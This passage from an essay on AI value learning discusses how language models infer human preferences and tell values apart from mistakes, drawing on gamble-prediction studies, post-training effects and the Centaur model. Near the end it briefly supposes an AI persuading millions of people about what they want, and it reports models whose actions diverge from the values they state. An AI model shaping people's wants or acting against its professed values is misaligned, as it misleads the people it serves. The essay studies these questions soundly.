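The smoker's friend may be unable to say how far she falls short of her own values, but he has passed judgement on her many times. Novels, advice columns and internet forums are full of similar judgements, such as "he only said it because he was drunk" and "she never really wanted the job", which separate what someone wanted from where they went wrong. A language model trained to predict enormous quantities of such text may therefore learn to separate values from mistakes as people do, without anyone having to write out the assumptions.

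In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests giving an AI these assumptions by pointing it at psychology research and telling it to take the research as roughly true. A model trained on human text may already know enough about anger to find "Thor is angry" a simple explanation, as people do.

The proposal respects Theorem 1 because it doesn't try to get values from behaviour alone. What people would say about the smoker is an observable fact, so a model can learn to predict it, and researchers can check the predictions by asking people. The normative assumption is again that what people say about each other is roughly right. Suppose *v* is the model's probability that most people would say she wants to quit, and *q* is the probability that a majority verdict of this kind is correct. Then

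P(she wants to quit) = *v* × *q* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *q*)

If *v* is 90% and *q* is 80%, the answer is 74%. More text can improve the estimate of *v*, but it can't determine *q*.

This one assumption covers drunkenness, temptation and misread labels, so nobody has to list them separately. But a model that learns people's judgements also learns their mistakes. Where people disagree, as liberals and conservatives did about the true self, someone has to decide whose judgements to use.

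### What language models assume about people

Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict a participant's choice between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 such problems, and at least 15 people had made a choice in each. The table shows how the models' predictions, made after reasoning step by step, correlated with the gamble that pays more on average and with what people chose.

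| Model | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. GPT-4o thus predicted that people would pursue money much more consistently than they did. Its predictions were much closer to expected value than the larger Llama model's, but no more accurate. When the researchers asked it to play a participant, its choices were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo seems to have sometimes ignored the probabilities.

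The researchers also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and these predictions were closer to what people had actually chosen. GPT-4o was evidently able to model less rational choices, even though it overestimated how rational people's choices would be.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues' students had ranked by how strongly each suggested that someone liked X. The models compared every pair of choices, which took 1,081 comparisons for each ranking. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the students', but a model that had learned only the Bayesian rule could have matched them as closely. The electric shocks are more informative, because there GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the students' and at no more than 0.74 with the Bayesian models. So where people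 differed from the Bayesian models, GPT-4o tended to differ in the same direction.

The models seem to have learned the human way of interpreting choices, including its assumption that others are more rational than they really are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, but they cite a 2006 study in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich compared people's choices with their predictions of others' choices. Those predictions were wrong in the same direction as the models'. Where people avoided risk, they expected others to avoid it less, and where they sought risk, they expected others to seek it less.

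It may have other causes, though. Editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from, and a model that reasons in steps can easily calculate an expected value and stop there. Whatever the cause, a system with this error would probably misread the woman who buys both lottery tickets and insurance, just as her neighbour did.

### Newer models

Those models date from 2024. Later models are far more capable but not always better at predicting people, partly because of how companies train them. A base model only learns to predict text. Companies then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, reason correctly and give answers that people approve of.

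In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, to compare models before and after post-training. Newer base models predicted the responses better than older ones, but post-training made almost every model's predictions worse. In the Qwen family, instruction training worsened predictions by an average of 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they appeared in every type of experiment and were largest for language and reasoning.

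Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger difference in games where people bargain, negotiate or try to persuade each other over several rounds. Base models predicted the human players better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers think that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people endorse, such as fairness, while real players bluff and retaliate. In single-round games, the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and with lotteries about twice as often. Post-training may therefore not explain why Liu and colleagues' models misjudged gamblers, although Shapira and colleagues' models answered without reasoning first.

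A tendency to predict what people endorse could help or hinder a system meant to learn their values. If someone asks the system what the smoker wants, its answer may be that she wants to be healthy, which she would endorse. But if it infers her values from her behaviour and assumes that people do what they endorse, it will treat every cigarette she smokes as evidence that she approves of smoking.

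A system might instead simulate people by running its own decision-making on their values. The more its decisions differ from theirs, the less well this would work. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models follow expected value more consistently than older ones when they make their own choices. The older models could also calculate it, but gave more weight to the rest of the scenario. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer from their own perspective when they should take someone else's. A model with both tendencies would predict that people maximise expected value because it does so itself, much as the surrogates expected patients to want what they themselves wanted.

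Models can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products. Like people, all of them chose the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat or an upgrade than when it was routine. The researchers were testing a theory that such contexts make people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where they could measure this, they found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. A model that assumed a shopper chose an expensive jam for the same reasons it would could therefore be wrong about what she cared about, even if it would have chosen the same jam.

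### Taking psychology research as roughly true

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) did something close to what Armstrong suggested. They gave summaries of research on loss aversion to GPT-4o and another model of the same generation. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and a number, λ, measures how much more. For example, someone with a λ above 1.2 would turn down a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, because losing $5 would outweigh winning $6 for them (5 × 1.2 = 6).

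When GPT-4o accepted or rejected such bets without any research to read, its λ was 1.09. After it read the summary of a review that found an average λ of 1.96 in people, its λ rose to 1.79, even though the research presents loss aversion as a bias. With a review that found a λ of 1.07, its λ was 1.04. The other model shifted in the same direction but by much less.

GPT-4o seems to have copied a tendency that the research described as a mistake. But the researchers had told it to answer using only the information provided, so copying may have been reasonable. Accepting a bet is also different from judging whether people who refuse it are making a mistake.

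The experiment still points to a difficulty with Armstrong's instruction. An AI that took the first review as roughly true would know that people often refuse bets that favour them. It might conclude that losing money matters twice as much to them as winning it, and protect them from small risks. Or it might conclude that they overreact to losses, and encourage them to take more bets. To choose, the AI needs to know whether loss aversion belongs in the reward function or the planner. Calling it a "bias" suggests the planner, but someone who hates losing could reasonably say it belongs in the reward function.

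Estimates of λ also differ between reviews. A third review that Yechiam and Tarabeih used put λ at 1.31, and the review that found 1.07 had reanalysed the same data that produced the estimate of 1.96. An AI could not treat all of these estimates as roughly true, so it would have to decide which to believe.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested how the models infer preferences from choices. They described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would also choose the larger amounts. Yet in every session GPT-4o concluded that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. Jern and colleagues' students, by contrast, seem to have considered that someone might just want more sweets. But Yechiam and Tarabeih also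 told the models that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which could have prompted the mistake.

### Learning what one person wants

Even a model that understood people in general would have to learn what the smoker in particular wants. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested whether GPT-5, Gemini and Claude could learn one investor's preferences from past choices. The investor, whom the researchers simulated, divides money between two assets. Only one of them will pay out, and each is equally likely to. The investor's utility is

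*U* = *w* × *u*(better outcome) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(worse outcome), where *w* = 1/(2 + β)

In this formula, β measures disappointment aversion, or how much extra weight the investor gives to the worse outcome. At β = 0 each outcome gets half the weight, and at β = 0.9 the worse one gets 66%. The function *u* captures ordinary risk aversion by describing how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to the investor.

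The models received up to 125 past choices and then recommended how to divide the money in 25 new problems. Their recommendations generally improved with more choices. GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, Gemini did best with investors who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned well across the widest range of investors. With no past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest expected return.

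Kim and colleagues could score the recommendations because they had created the investor, who always chose optimally. They had also decided to treat giving 66% of the weight to an outcome with a 50% chance as a preference. An economist could instead call it a misjudged probability and advise the same investor to weigh the outcomes equally. The investor's past choices fit both views, so learning to predict them perfectly wouldn't be enough to determine which advice to give.

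*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* uses a language model for only part of the inference. In its main example, someone passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until she can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. She probably wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about her tastes, each with a starting probability of 5%, and supplied the likelihoods for Bayes' rule.

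| Method | Probability that she prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican food |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Bayes' rule | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 1.2% |

When the Japanese restaurant was open and she turned back anyway, the combined method lowered the probability to 0.3%. GPT-4o evidently had enough information about how people act on their tastes but was bad at drawing the conclusion by itself.

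The combined method still assumes that the person pursues her tastes sensibly. But a language model generates the hypotheses, so they could also include giving in to temptation or misreading a sign, even if no programmer had thought of those mistakes. The method could then get people's short list of likely mistakes from text.

Describing a person to a model may not help much. Binz, Akata and colleagues told models the age, gender, nationality and education of participants in Psych-201, along with any diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely changed how well the models predicted each person, even in experiments where age is known to matter. Similarly, spouses and children predicting a patient's wishes did no better than a rule based on what most people want.

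### Predicting choices without explaining them

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 language model on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, typically assigned a probability of about 64% to new participants' actual responses, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It predicted responses better than those models in all but one experiment.

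Centaur also predicted well in some unfamiliar experiments. After training on a task about spaceships, it could predict what people did in a version about magic carpets. It predicted people's responses to logic problems better than Llama did too, although its training had included none. In later work on Psych-201, Centaur again predicted people's behavior better than Llama did on tasks it had not seen. So further training on human behavior doesn't have to make a model less like people.

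But even a perfect version of Centaur would only reproduce the smoker's policy, and Theorem 1 shows that this policy is compatible with any reward function. Wang (2026) makes a similar point about gambles in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*. Risk aversion, loss aversion, a rule of thumb and noise can each explain the same choices, so predicting the choices does not show which of these produced them.

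Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that a model like Centaur could fit almost any regular data. If people's memories of events grew clearer over time, Centaur could learn that as easily as it learns that they fade, whereas a serious theory of memory would rule it out. Centaur's developers had found that it predicted people's responses in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that its training made it specific to humans, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method would have worked equally well on a very different species.

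Asking a model to explain its predictions doesn't solve the problem either. Wang points out that a system could predict a choice and then attach a plausible story to it, much as people did when they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A real explanation should pass tests that a made-up one would fail. For example, if the explanation is that someone refused a bet because of loss aversion, researchers could describe the same outcomes as gains and see whether that person accepts.

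Such tests could show what caused a choice, but someone would still have to decide whether the cause was a value or a mistake. The hopeful argument relies on people's judgements to decide this, but Centaur learned from their choices. A large collection of judgements about which choices were mistakes, from people with different cultures and moral views, would help more with this than another ten million choices.

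### What might stay human

A sceptic could say that people's judgements of each other depend on having similar bodies and upbringings, which a machine lacks. Orr and colleagues note that nothing in Centaur's design corresponds to the gradual evolution of specialised abilities in the brain, and that it doesn't learn from its surroundings as people do. The friend who failed to give up biscuits can use his own craving to understand the smoker's, but as far as anyone knows, a language model has never had a craving to draw on.

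This lack of experience does cause some errors. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses variations on a standard test of whether someone can track another person's false belief. One variation uses a transparent bag, and language models often miss that the person can see what is inside. The review attributes many such errors to models having learned about the world through language alone. Spelling out what the bag's transparency implies fixes many of them.

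People have described cravings at great length, though cravings may be harder to describe than bags. A doctor who has never smoked can learn from her patients what it is like to want a cigarette, and a language model has access to many more accounts than she does. Scripts are even easier to learn from text, because so many stories follow them. And if Lewis is right that common-sense principles define what a desire is, a machine that had learned to apply them would be as good an interpreter as a person. So for familiar situations, there is little reason to think that only humans could have these assumptions.

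Unfamiliar situations are harder for a machine. A person can judge a new situation by imagining herself in it and noticing how she reacts. A machine without the same reactions has to extrapolate from people's past judgements, and more than one rule may fit them. Suppose everything written about smokers fits both the rule that a person's real values are those she endorses when she is calm and the rule that they are whatever is better for her health. Under both rules, a smoker who calmly says she wants to quit really does value quitting. Now suppose she takes a new pill that makes smokers content to smoke. Her friends, who had taken her cigarettes away, should return them under the first rule but keep them under the second.

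People might not extrapolate any better than machines. Her friends would probably disagree about the pill, and each would tend to judge it by his own view of smoking. Healthy people are often wrong about what they would want if they were ill. Armstrong himself expects human empathy to start failing with people who have modified themselves. If people have no settled judgement about a case, a machine can't learn one from them, and it would be unfair to call this a defect of the machine.

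But a machine's errors could matter more. A friend who misjudges the smoker harms only her, whereas a widely used AI could make the same mistake about millions of smokers. Her friends can also change their minds after seeing how she does on the pill for a year, while a model whose training has ended keeps the judgements it learned before the pill existed. Its developers could keep asking people for new judgements, but the AI may have spent that year telling people what they want, and the experiments with false feedback suggest that some of them would have come to agree with it.

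### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An AI given Armstrong's instruction would at best learn what people want. Its designers would still have to make it act on that knowledge as people would want, because the knowledge could also be used to exploit them. A confidence trickster may understand his victims' wishes better than their friends do, and a tobacco company could use an accurate model of smokers' values to work out when their resolve is weakest.

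Language models don't always act on what they appear to know. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a gap in leading models between how well they understand other minds and how well they perform as agents. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts looked for a similar gap between the priorities models express and how they behave. They instructed models to play characters who gave different weights to their own earnings, other people's earnings, equality and the environment. The models then completed 15 standard tests of these preferences and played three games in which selfish choices harm the group.

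The preferences the tests revealed did not consistently predict how the models played. Preferences inferred from one game were better predictors of play in the others. A model in the role of an environmentalist might therefore answer every test question as an environmentalist would and still take too many fish from a shared lake.

To infer preferences from the games, Abels and colleagues had to make assumptions about the models' planners. They allowed for models that discount the future, sometimes look only one step ahead, repeat their last move or choose at random. The model that takes too many fish may not care about the lake, or it may care but fail to look beyond the next round. To know whether it has acquired human values, people have to decide between these explanations, as the smoker's friends do with her, but they can't assume that its mind works like theirs.
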